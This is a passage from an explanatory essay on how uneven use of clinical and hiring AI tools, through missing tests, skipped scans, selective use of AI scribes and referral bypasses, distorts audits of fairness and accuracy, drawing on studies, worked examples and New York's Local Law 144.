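An audit against recorded diagnoses finds equal sensitivity in the two groups, although the alert misses 55 more ill people in group B than in group A. The audit makes group B look better off, with 75 missed cases to group A's 100. It also counts correct alerts for untested patients as false alarms, 20 in group A and 40 in group B, so the tool seems to raise more false alarms for group B. Because group B has fewer recorded cases, a hospital might conclude that group B needs less attention.

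Training a new model on these records would not always widen the gap. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens studied cases in which the model has the same kinds of information about everyone and only the diagnoses are missing. If the groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, a model cannot tell them apart. The missing diagnoses from one group then affect its predictions for both, and it ranks patients equally well in each. Missing tests still harms the undertested patients, but the model doesn't add to the gap.

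The result can change if one group has more of the characteristics that raise risk. Undertesting that group can make the model worse for it, while undertesting the lower-risk group does not create a gap under the paper's simplifying assumptions. Problems can also arise if the same symptoms mean different things in each group, as they may for men and women with heart attacks. If staff use a model's low scores to decide whom not to test, they will record still fewer diagnoses in the undertested group, and the next model will learn from those records.

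*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes correcting for uneven testing by estimating how often doctors would have diagnosed a rarely tested group if they had tested it more. In simulations, an uncorrected model predicted too few cases in the underdiagnosed group, with 1.34 observed cases for each predicted one. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02. Among real patients without diabetes, it reduced the ratio for kidney disease from 1.55 to 1.01. The simulated result is easier to trust because the researchers knew who was ill, while the correction for real patients depends on assumptions about people who had no test.

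### Testing by race, sex and language

Measured differences in testing are mostly smaller than in the example and don't all go in the same direction. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white emergency patients at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The study matched visits one to one by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, which rates how urgently a patient needs care. This gave 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

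Before matching, 69.6% of white patients in Boston had a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients. Matching reduced the gap from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, so most of it reflected other differences between the two groups, such as age. The results in Ann Arbor were similar. Nurses may judge urgency differently for Black and white patients, so matching on triage scores could hide some bias, but the pattern was the same when the scores were left out.

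Several other studies used records from the Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, whose intensive care database is popular with AI researchers. *Moving beyond the empty cell* describes one of these analyses. The table compares the hospital's Black and white patients after adjustment or matching.

| Measurement | Setting | White patients | Black patients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
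| Complete blood count | Emergency | 63.0% | 61.3% | Chang and colleagues |
| Blood culture | Emergency | 10.3% | 9.5% | Chang and colleagues |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | Emergency | 17.2% | 19.3% | Chang and colleagues |
| Blood pressure readings in 24 hours | Intensive care | 34.2 | 32.8 | Shi and colleagues |
| Oxygen readings in 24 hours | Intensive care | 30.6 | 28.8 | Shi and colleagues |
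| Lactate on the first day | Intensive care, sepsis | baseline | 19% higher odds | Pradhan and colleagues |
| Blood sugar tests | Intensive care | baseline | 6% more often | *Moving beyond the empty cell* |

Black patients at a single hospital got fewer of some measurements and more of others. An alert's designers could not correct for this with one adjustment for race, because the effect would depend on which measurements the alert uses.

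The lactate result is the best evidence against a simple pattern of undertesting in sepsis care. Among 15,601 patients, Pradhan and colleagues also found no significant difference in first-day testing by sex or English proficiency, although women had about 6% fewer lactate tests over their stay. However, every patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which means staff must have suspected an infection at some point. The study therefore could not detect undertesting among people whose sepsis nobody suspected.

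Larger differences appeared when staff at the same Boston hospital had to ask for help themselves. Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*, studied 93,728 emergency visits. Staff could make two kinds of urgent call, a "trigger" based on fairly objective criteria, such as abnormal vital signs, or a "priority assessment", which they could request simply because a patient worried them.

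Black patients had 12% lower odds of a trigger than white patients, but 28% lower odds of a priority assessment. The odds of a priority assessment were also 22% lower for Hispanic patients, and 15% lower for people who preferred a language other than English. The odds of a trigger did not differ significantly by language overall. The gaps seem to have been larger where there was more room for judgement, but the researchers did not adjust for vital signs or the patient's complaint, so differences in illness could explain some of this.

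These calls were between people and did not involve AI. They suggest that an automatic score has an advantage because it does not depend on whether a nurse feels worried. But that advantage is smaller if the score needs a test that a worried nurse or doctor would order.

Counts from Wong and colleagues imply that the recorded sepsis rate was 1.6 to 2.2 times as high in white patients as in Black patients across the four health systems they studied. Age may explain much of this gap, since white emergency patients were typically nine years older than Black ones at both hospitals in the matched study. Staff may also have missed more sepsis in Black patients, but the matched difference in blood cultures, 10.3% against 9.5%, is far too small to explain the gap on its own.

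Wong and colleagues checked the newer Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* covered 198,494 hospital visits and found that a sepsis model ranked Black patients at least as accurately as white patients under three definitions of sepsis. The number of sepsis cases, however, ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

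Both checks relied on recorded diagnoses, so neither can rule out the problem in the worked example. Wong and colleagues also report how many patients they excluded for lacking an early blood count, but they break this down only by hospital. A breakdown by race would show whether the small racial gap in blood count testing leads to a gap in who gets a usable score.

### Too few tests or too many

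A lower testing rate can mean better care. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, examined 3.68 million emergency visits by patients discharged with a diagnosis of chest pain, abdominal pain, fainting, nausea or vomiting. Black patients had lower odds of related tests than white patients. The researchers suggest that hospitals may have overtested the white patients, since none of the patients in the study received a more serious diagnosis.

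This choice of patients makes overtesting a plausible explanation, but it leaves out the people who most needed tests. A hospital that sent a Black patient home with an undiagnosed heart attack might have recorded the visit as simple chest pain. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues likewise say that the gaps in their matched study could come from undertesting one group or overtesting the other.

Doctors can test too much and too little at the same time. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with a model's estimates of risk. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low but left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died. Raising or lowering the overall testing rate would have fixed one mistake but made the other worse, so hospitals would have done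 better to change which patients they tested.

More testing also gives an alert more chances to go off. Even with the newer Epic model, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at the thresholds Wong and colleagues used. A false alert can lead to needless antibiotics, and frequent false alerts can lead staff to ignore the system. So if staff test one group more closely than its risk justifies, the alert may lead them to overtreat that group and neglect another.

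Designers can make alerts depend less on which tests were ordered by using measurements that staff take from nearly everyone. Kamran and colleagues' simple comparison model did this, but its AUROC before staff acted was 0.51, barely better than guessing. The newer Epic model's better results suggest that a model can be accurate before staff suspect illness, although its first-hour gap means it still depends on an early blood count. Vital signs don't fully solve the problem either, since staff took them less often from Black intensive care patients in Boston.

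### Stroke software that needs a scan

Software that reads medical images depends more obviously on a doctor's order. Some hospitals use AI to detect a blockage in one of the large arteries that supply the brain, so that specialists can remove the clot quickly. The software reads a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show blood vessels. It can run automatically on every such scan, but a doctor must order the scan first.

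The accuracy figures cover only patients who had the scan. *Bibliometric and visualized analysis of the application of artificial intelligence in stroke* cites an early test on 477 patients in which the software detected 94% of blockages. In *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package*, six hospitals admitted 1,391 people with a stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack, and 964 of them (69.3%) had a CT angiogram in the emergency room. After further exclusions, the researchers tested the software on 796 people, or 57% of those admitted.

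The other patients didn't necessarily need the software. Doctors may reasonably skip the scan if a patient's symptoms have already passed, or choose another kind of imaging. But the 1,391 patients don't include anyone whose stroke the hospital failed to recognise, so the true share of stroke patients who had the scan was probably lower than 69.3%.

Access to the scan can also differ between groups. *Diagnostic Limitations, Patient Characteristics, and Confounding Factors Impacting Neurotologic Lesion Imaging* summarises a 2014 study of 210,212 stroke admissions in the United States. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, had 33% lower odds of having a CT or MRI scan of the head's blood vessels than privately insured patients, and uninsured patients had 22% lower odds. These gaps remained after adjustment for age, sex, race and hospital characteristics.

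If 60% of privately insured patients with a blocked artery have a CT angiogram, odds that are 33% lower would mean that about 50% of Medicaid patients with a blocked artery have one. Software that detects 94% of blockages on the scans would then find 56 out of every 100 blockages among privately insured patients and 47 out of 100 among Medicaid patients. A model audit on the scans would measure a 94% detection rate for both groups.

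The real gap could be smaller, because doctors are more likely to scan patients with severe symptoms, who are also more likely to have a blockage. The data also predate the trials that made clot removal a standard treatment in 2015 and gave doctors a stronger reason to order these scans. Still, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of AI tools for medical imaging in the United States, cites several studies in which patients from ethnic minorities were less likely to get diagnostic scans.

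A missing scan is easier to notice than a missing blood test. A sepsis model can produce a low score even when a blood test is missing, and staff may mistake that score for evidence that the patient is well. Stroke software produces no result without a scan, so a hospital can count the stroke patients the software never assessed and compare their insurance, ethnicity and language with those of the patients it did assess.

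## Why clinicians call a tool for one patient and not another

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. The doctor usually starts the recording, so hospital records contain a separate choice for every visit. These choices are easier to compare across patients than the choices of viewer in German breast screening, which depended largely on one tag.

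*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains how an AI scribe works. Speech recognition software turns a recording of the visit into a transcript, other software identifies who said what, and the system then drafts a note for the doctor to correct. Mistakes are more likely when people talk over each other or speak with an accent, or when there is background noise. The software can also record a doctor's question as a statement by the patient. Doctors therefore have practical reasons to expect better notes from some visits than from others.

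### Scribes in emergency departments

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Adoption and Documentation Time in the Emergency Department* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,740 visits at Stanford during the first eight months of a voluntary AI scribe rollout. Doctors used the scribe in 976 visits (11.2%). They used it more often for video consultations, less urgent cases and patients who did not need an interpreter.

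A patient's chance of getting the AI scribe depended heavily on the doctor. In *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes in the emergency department*, Pelletier, Wolski and Rush (2026) report that the nine doctors who used the scribe most, out of 92, accounted for 70.5% of the scribed visits. If all 92 had seen equal numbers of patients, those nine would have used the scribe about 80% of the time and the others less than 4% of the time.

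Clinicians also used the scribe less often for patients in the second most urgent of five categories. These patients made up 6.8% of scribed visits and 14.8% of the rest, which implies that clinicians used the scribe in about 5.5% of their visits and 12% of everyone else's.

The median time spent on notes was 65 seconds shorter with the scribe, but the study did not adjust this figure for differences between the visits. Pelletier and colleagues doubt that comparing patients with the same urgency score is enough, because one such patient may go home from a chair in the fast-track area while another needs a hospital bed.

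The Stanford team used a better method in its next study. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, examined 10,344 visits over 13 months, including the period of the first study. Doctors used the scribe in 18.2% of them. The paper's counts give these call rates:

| Patients | Eligible visits | Call rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by video | 1,424 | 39.7% |
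| Treated in chairs | 2,925 | 24.6% |
| Seen in triage or the lobby | 3,341 | 10.2% |
| Treated in beds | 2,654 | 9.6% |
| Arrived by ambulance | 752 | 9.3% |
| Needed an interpreter | 2,187 | 16.9% |
| Did not need an interpreter | 8,157 | 18.5% |

The interpreter gap is small enough to be due to chance, but these are raw rates, so a larger gap could still exist within some treatment areas or among some doctors. Patients seen by video, however, were four times as likely to get the scribe as patients in beds. Patients who got the scribe were also slightly younger, with a median age of 38 compared with 41.

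The study adjusted for age, urgency, number of diagnoses, treatment area and doctor, which reduced the estimated time saved from 81 seconds to 73. Also adjusting for race, language and need for an interpreter hardly changed the estimate. But the researchers could not rule out that doctors chose patients they expected to be straightforward, for example because the patients seemed cooperative.

Two of their checks addressed this problem. In the first, they looked at tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders, and found little difference between scribed and other visits. This is useful evidence against doctors having picked easier patients for the scribe, because those patients should need less of that work too. In the second, they randomly shuffled which of each doctor's visits counted as scribed, and the time saving disappeared. The saving would have disappeared even if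 doctors had used the scribe for easy visits, because shuffling breaks that link too.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments run by Inova, a health system in Virginia. About half the clinicians (166 of 329) used an AI scribe, but the typical user used it for only 16.2% of their notes, and nobody used it for every note.

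At Inova, scribed patients were slightly older than the others, whereas at Stanford they were younger. They differed little in urgency at Inova. The paper reports 26,583 AI notes but 42,610 visits with at least one AI note, which cannot both be right if each note belongs to one visit. This makes the patient comparisons less reliable than the sample size suggests.

The Inova researchers adjusted for age, urgency, how patients arrived and where they went afterwards. They also compared each clinician's scribed notes with that clinician's other notes, and found no difference in editing time. This does not necessarily contradict the Stanford result, because Inova's measure left out the time clinicians spent composing a first draft, which is where a scribe should help most. Comparing clinicians with themselves accounts for some writing faster than others, but not for their reasons for using the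 scribe with one patient and not another.

None of the three studies modelled which patients got the scribe after adjusting for other factors, or recorded why a doctor left it off. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest several reasons, including language, noise, inconvenience and distrust, but say they could not test them.

### Expected accuracy

Speech recognition works worse for some speakers. Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, cite a 2020 test in which five commercial systems averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. In a 2024 test on home-care conversations, also in their review, even the most accurate of four systems made a median of 50 errors per 100 words for Black patients and 33 for white patients.

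Newer software has not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. They compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems recognised worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 errors per 100 words, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

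Transcription errors do not always lead to errors in the note, though. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* tested a scribe on simulated consultations with seven accents and found no significant difference in the number of errors in its summaries. The software did recognise far fewer words when speakers had certain speech impairments. The consultations took place under controlled conditions, and the software could perform worse for accented speakers in a noisy emergency department.

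Clinicians have more reason for caution when a visit involves two languages. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found lower-quality summaries for patients who switched languages during a consultation, but no differences by age, background or education. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes in simulated visits that used both English and Spanish, though a doctor who speaks no Spanish would probably write down many of the same mistakes.

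So doctors have some evidence for avoiding the scribe when a patient keeps changing language, but they are probably being too cautious if they avoid it for everyone with a foreign accent.

### Convenience

Stanford's doctors used the scribe most where it seemed to save the most time. The estimated saving was about 110 seconds per video consultation, 84 per patient in a chair and 69 per patient in a bed. Video consultations have fewer interruptions, while a doctor in a busy treatment area has to take out a phone, start the recording and later check the draft. For a short visit with a standard note, typing may be quicker.

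This can create a gap in use between groups even if no doctor thinks about group membership. If older or disabled patients more often arrive by ambulance and need beds, doctors will use the scribe less often for them. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, a survey of British GPs, found slightly less use in areas where more people had disabilities, but it didn't follow individual patients.

In a study of more than 1,800 clinicians who had adopted an AI scribe, only 32% used it for more than half of their visits, according to RheumNow. That 32% saved three times as much documentation time as the others. Frequent use may make the tool more efficient, or clinicians who benefit most may choose to use it most.

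### Confidence in one's own judgement

Whether people hand a task to an AI also depends on how well they think they can do it themselves. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 online participants to imagine they were farmers and predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a simple rule for one crop, which made them fairly accurate, but had to work out their own rule for the other. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI.

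The AI either predicted both crops as well as possible or made systematic errors on one of them. A rational participant would ignore its errors on one crop when deciding whether to delegate predictions for the other. But when the AI made errors on the hard crop, participants delegated the easy one less, although the AI was still the better choice for it. When it made errors on the easy crop, they delegated the hard one more.

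By analogy, a doctor who sees an AI scribe garble an interpreted conversation might also stop using it for routine visits, where it works well. That would narrow the gap between patients without helping anyone. The participants were not clinicians and had no patients to choose between, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether this happens in hospitals.

Doctors' preferences about writing also matter. Pelletier and colleagues say that early users of scribes at their own hospital tend to accept variation in how a note tells the patient's story, while doctors who avoid scribes often write longer notes. British GPs with more than five years' experience were more likely to use scribes than newer ones, so greater experience does not seem to put doctors off.

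### Consent

Sometimes the patient decides whether the tool is used. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* surveyed 2,202 patients, of whom 73.6% wanted their clinician to use the scribe at a future visit and 18.9% did not. The survey probably missed many people who had refused the recording. Only 7.3% of respondents were Hispanic and 4.1% were Black, so it provides little evidence on whether those groups refuse more often.

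A clinician on the blog drgigimagan describes Spanish-speaking patients who say less when the scribe is on, and a colleague who uses it less for that reason. This is only an anecdote, but the patients may be worried about who will hear the recording, which a better speech recogniser would not fix. Immigrants may have more reason to worry than most.

Emergency patients may also be too ill to consent to the scribe. If the record shows only that the scribe was off, a hospital can't tell whether the patient refused, the patient couldn't consent, or the doctor chose not to use it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* recommends recording refusals and the reasons for them.

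### Pay

Scribes bring in slightly more revenue, mainly by letting clinicians see more patients. Healthcare Dive reports a study in which adopting a scribe was associated with 1.7% more visits a week and $167 more revenue a month per clinician. Wolfe and Welsh cite another study that estimated the gain at about $3,044 a year per doctor. These amounts may encourage a clinic to buy a scribe, but neither study tested whether money affects which patients clinicians use it for.

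### Legal liability

A doctor who fears being sued for a tool's mistakes may use it less for the patients it serves worst. A 2024 US rule bars health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) presents a purely theoretical model of how such liability could affect doctors and AI companies, with no data on what doctors do.

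In the model, a doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is right, and can consult an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. If the doctor follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, the doctor pays a liability cost. Leaving out any fee or cost for using the AI, the doctor should consult it when

$$q < \rho - \frac{\ell}{b}(1-\rho)$$

Here $q$ is the doctor's confidence in the likelier treatment before consulting the AI, $\rho$ is the AI's accuracy for that group, $b$ is the benefit of the right treatment, and $\ell$ is the liability cost.

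Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time for the advantaged group and 80% for the disadvantaged one, and the doctor's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Without liability, the doctor consults the AI for 80% of advantaged patients and 60% of disadvantaged ones. If the liability cost is half the benefit of the right treatment, the share of disadvantaged patients for whom the doctor consults the AI falls to 40%. A rule meant to protect these patients therefore reduces their access to a tool that would have helped many of them.

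Higher liability can reverse this effect by giving the company more reason to improve the AI for the disadvantaged group. If it raised that group's accuracy to 90%, the discrimination liability would disappear and both groups would have a call rate of 80%. But Luan and colleagues also find that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, for example if the company meets the requirement mainly by making the tool less accurate for the advantaged group. Paying doctors to use AI can add to the harm by encouraging them to use it in unsuitable cases.

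It is unclear how much doctors fear this liability in practice. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but an executive order had directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. The model also fits diagnostic tools better than scribes, which do not recommend treatments.

### The case for selective use

A doctor who avoids a tool where it works badly may be protecting the patient. In the example above, even without liability, a doctor who cares only about patients' health uses the AI for 80% of one group and 60% of the other, because it is less often worth consulting for the second group. Forcing the two rates to be equal would make some patients' care worse.

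The same argument applies to scribes. An error in a medicine's name or dose can mislead the next doctor who reads the note. Wolfe and Welsh think Stanford's doctors probably had legitimate concerns about noisy rooms and conversations held through an interpreter. Patients may not lose much without a scribe, either. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI notes were consistently worse than those written by clinicians, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

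This is a good defence of a doctor's decision about one patient, but a weaker one when every doctor in a hospital makes the same decision for years, because the tool's performance data then no longer include its failures.

Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes from ordinary visits and 20% of notes from visits with an interpreter. Suppose also that doctors use it for half of ordinary visits but only 5% of visits with an interpreter.

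| | Ordinary visits | Interpreted visits | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Scribed notes | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Notes with a serious error | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Error rate in the log | 5% | 20% | 5.4% |

The overall error rate in the log is 5.4%, but it would be 8% if doctors used the scribe for every patient. Breaking the results down by group may not reveal the problem, because ten notes from interpreted visits have about a one in nine chance of containing no serious errors. If doctors used the scribe for only the simplest of the interpreted visits, the logged error rate would be even lower.

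Published research has a similar gap. *Beyond Time Saved* observes that most evaluations of AI scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 tests in developers' technical reports for the speech recognition systems they studied took any account of different accents. Performance on standard American English stayed good from one generation of systems to the next, while the error rate for some minority accents rose by as much as 65 percentage points.

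Patients who rarely get the scribe also miss any benefit it brings. At Inova, after adjustment, 82.0% of patients gave the top rating for how well the doctor listened when the doctor used the scribe, compared with 76.6% when the doctor didn't. If interpreted patients would gain as much, the gap in the worked example would mean about 24 fewer top ratings per 1,000 of their visits. Stanford's much smaller gap would mean about one fewer.

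A hospital can test how well the scribe works in doubtful cases while still letting doctors avoid using it there. With the patient's permission, the scribe could draft a note silently while the doctor writes the note as usual, and a reviewer could later check the unused draft against the recording. For interpreted visits, the reviewer would need to speak both languages to catch any errors by the interpreter.

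## Hiring screens that some applicants never pass through

Employers often decide whether to use an AI screen for a whole vacancy before anyone applies, whereas doctors decide at each visit whether to start an AI scribe. Some candidates then reach an interview by a route that avoids the screen. The hiring process can therefore treat applicants unequally even when the screen gives equal treatment to everyone it scores.

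### From vacancy to interview

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's hiring software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), each customer switches on and configures the AI features itself. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch brings up past applicants for recruiters to consider.

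With software like this, a hiring process might run as follows:

1. The employer decides which vacancies will use an AI screen. It might use one for call-centre jobs with thousands of applicants but not for senior posts.
2. The employer decides which features to switch on.
3. Candidates arrive. Some apply online, a recruiter finds others, and employees refer people they know. The employer may send the referred candidates straight to an interview.
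4. Some employers let applicants ask for a human instead of the AI.
5. The tool scores everyone who is left.
6. A recruiter decides how much weight to give the score and whom to interview.

Each group's call rate depends on the first four steps. A referred candidate gains an advantage by skipping a strict screen, and a past applicant loses a chance if the recruiter never uses Fetch for a job that would have suited them.

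### An equal screen with an unequal bypass

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups apply for jobs at a company. Employees referred 200 applicants in group A and 50 in group B, and the company interviews everyone with a referral. The AI screen passes 20% of the remaining applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Referred and interviewed without a screen | 200 | 50 |
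| Screened by AI | 800 | 950 |
| Passed by the screen | 160 (20%) | 190 (20%) |
| Total interviews | 360 (36%) | 240 (24%) |

If the company then hires one in ten of the people it interviews, it hires 36 from group A and 24 from group B. An audit of the screen would find no difference between the groups.

If $b$ is the share of a group that bypasses the screen and $s$ is the share of the others who pass it, the group's interview rate is

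$$I = b + (1-b)s$$

A referral helps an applicant more when the screen is harder to pass. Group B's interview rate would be 88% of group A's if the screen passed half of the people it scored, but only 52% if it passed 10%. An employer that tightens its screen because it receives many more applications therefore widens the gap, even if it changes nothing about referrals.

The company could close the gap by having the screen pass about 33% of people from group B instead of 20%, but the screen would then look biased against group A.

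A bypass can also make a fair screen look unfair by changing who is left for it to score. Suppose 250 people in each group are strong candidates, and 80% of referred people are strong. That leaves 90 strong candidates among the 800 screened applicants in group A, and 210 among the 950 in group B. A perfect screen would pass 11% of group A and 22% of group B. Every strong candidate in both groups would get an interview, as would 40 weaker referred candidates from group A and 10 from group B. But an auditor comparing the screen's pass rates might conclude that it discriminates against group A, the group with more referrals.

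Employers have reasons to value referrals. If a colleague knows something about a person's work that a CV doesn't show, it is sensible to interview that person without a screen. Recruiters can also bypass the screen to reach groups who seldom apply. But the company in the example cannot defend its process by citing its screen's equal pass rates, because the screen did not cause the gap.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

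American employers often summarise this kind of gap with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example, group B's impact ratio is 1.00 at the screen and 0.67 for the whole route to an interview.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the four-fifths rule, also called the 80% rule, as a rule of thumb from federal anti-discrimination practice. A ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation but doesn't prove discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't prove that a process is fair.

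City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires yearly bias audits, in which auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The selection rates are 52% and 44%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

Small groups can make the impact ratio unstable. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, so their ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

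When a tool gives scores and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison may be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose two groups are equally large and half of each scores above the median, but 15% of group A and 5% of group B are in the top tenth. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer that interviews only the top tenth will interview three times as many people from group A as from group B.

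### Who counts in a New York audit

The city's law covers tools that help decide which candidates advance, including at an early stage. Its rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position in the way the employer requires. Under the city's guidance, the law doesn't apply when employers use a tool to scan a bank of CVs, contact potential candidates or invite applications. A recruiter could therefore use AI to decide who hears about a job without needing an audit of that search.

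The rules are less clear about people who bypass the tool. They define the selection rate as the number of people selected from a group divided by the number in that group who applied or were up for promotion. An auditor using that definition would count the referred applicants in the example and find a ratio of 0.67. But the rules also call for "historical data", which they define as data collected while an employer used the tool to assess candidates. An auditor with only that data will leave out the referred applicants and find a ratio of 1.00. The rules don't require employers to record who bypassed the tool.

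The table shows how this would probably work for different people.

| Person | Place in the required audit |
|---|---|
| An applicant whom the tool scored, with known sex and race | Included in the ratios |
| An applicant whom the tool scored, with unknown sex or race | Counted, but left out of the ratios |
| A referred applicant who skipped the tool | Probably missing from the data |
| Someone the tool passed over in a search of old CVs | Left out |
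| Someone who gave up before submitting an application | Left out |
| An applicant whose score was not the main factor | Usually left out, because the law may not cover the tool |

People of unknown sex or race can be a large group. The city's worked example has 250 of them, roughly 9% of everyone the tool assessed. In an extreme case, if all 250 were Black and the tool had selected 50 of them, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.66. The city forbids auditors to fill in the missing details with inferred demographic data. It lets them leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish its selection rate.

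The required categories do not include age or disability, so a New York audit would not have detected the absence of older workers that Galdón-Clavell noticed in Barcelona, even if its data had covered the whole workforce.

An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The users do not need to have used the tool for the same type of job. Suppose a large employer's tool selects 450 of 900 people in each of groups A and B, while a small employer's selects 40 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. The small employer's own impact ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.96.

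### Employers that decide the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and have different obligations because one gives the score more weight. Applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives the score.

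To find out how employers used this discretion, the researchers asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each site and found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

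These seemingly low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other jobs, such as warehouse work.

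The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but, in order to comply, not for New York jobs. Its New York applicants therefore had a call rate of zero because of where the job was. Whether they gained depends on how its recruiters treat applicants when they don't use the tool, and the law does not require anyone to audit that.

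The published audits may be unusually favourable too. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with worse results had a reason to keep them private. Fines under the law are at most $1,500 per violation, or about $547,500 for a year of daily violations. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help the plaintiffs.

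New York State's Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded in a December 2025 audit that enforcement was "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

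The city department checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had already published an audit, which is why the department knew to check them. Even a perfect review of these companies would have missed employers that used a tool but published no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance given how few complaints could reach it. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up ways to find violations nobody had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt.

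Enforcement may be getting stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), written by the law firm WilmerHale for its clients, reported that the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner had made algorithmic decisions an early priority. More inspectors could find more missing audits, but extending those audits to referred candidates or CV searches would require a change to the rules.

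### The employer's switch in *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday has raised, on a much larger scale, the question of who passed through an AI screen. Derek Mobley alleges that the company's applicant recommendation system disadvantaged people because of their race, age and disability. He claims that Workday is liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, rather than as the employer itself, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

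In May 2025, a federal court in California gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim if they had applied to an employer that used Workday's AI features to evaluate them. Workday argued that the features could affect applicants differently at different employers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the court held that such differences did not defeat the claim if a unified policy had an overall discriminatory effect that statistics could prove.

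The court then had to find the people who qualified, although applicants generally cannot tell which features an employer has switched on. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out three stages:

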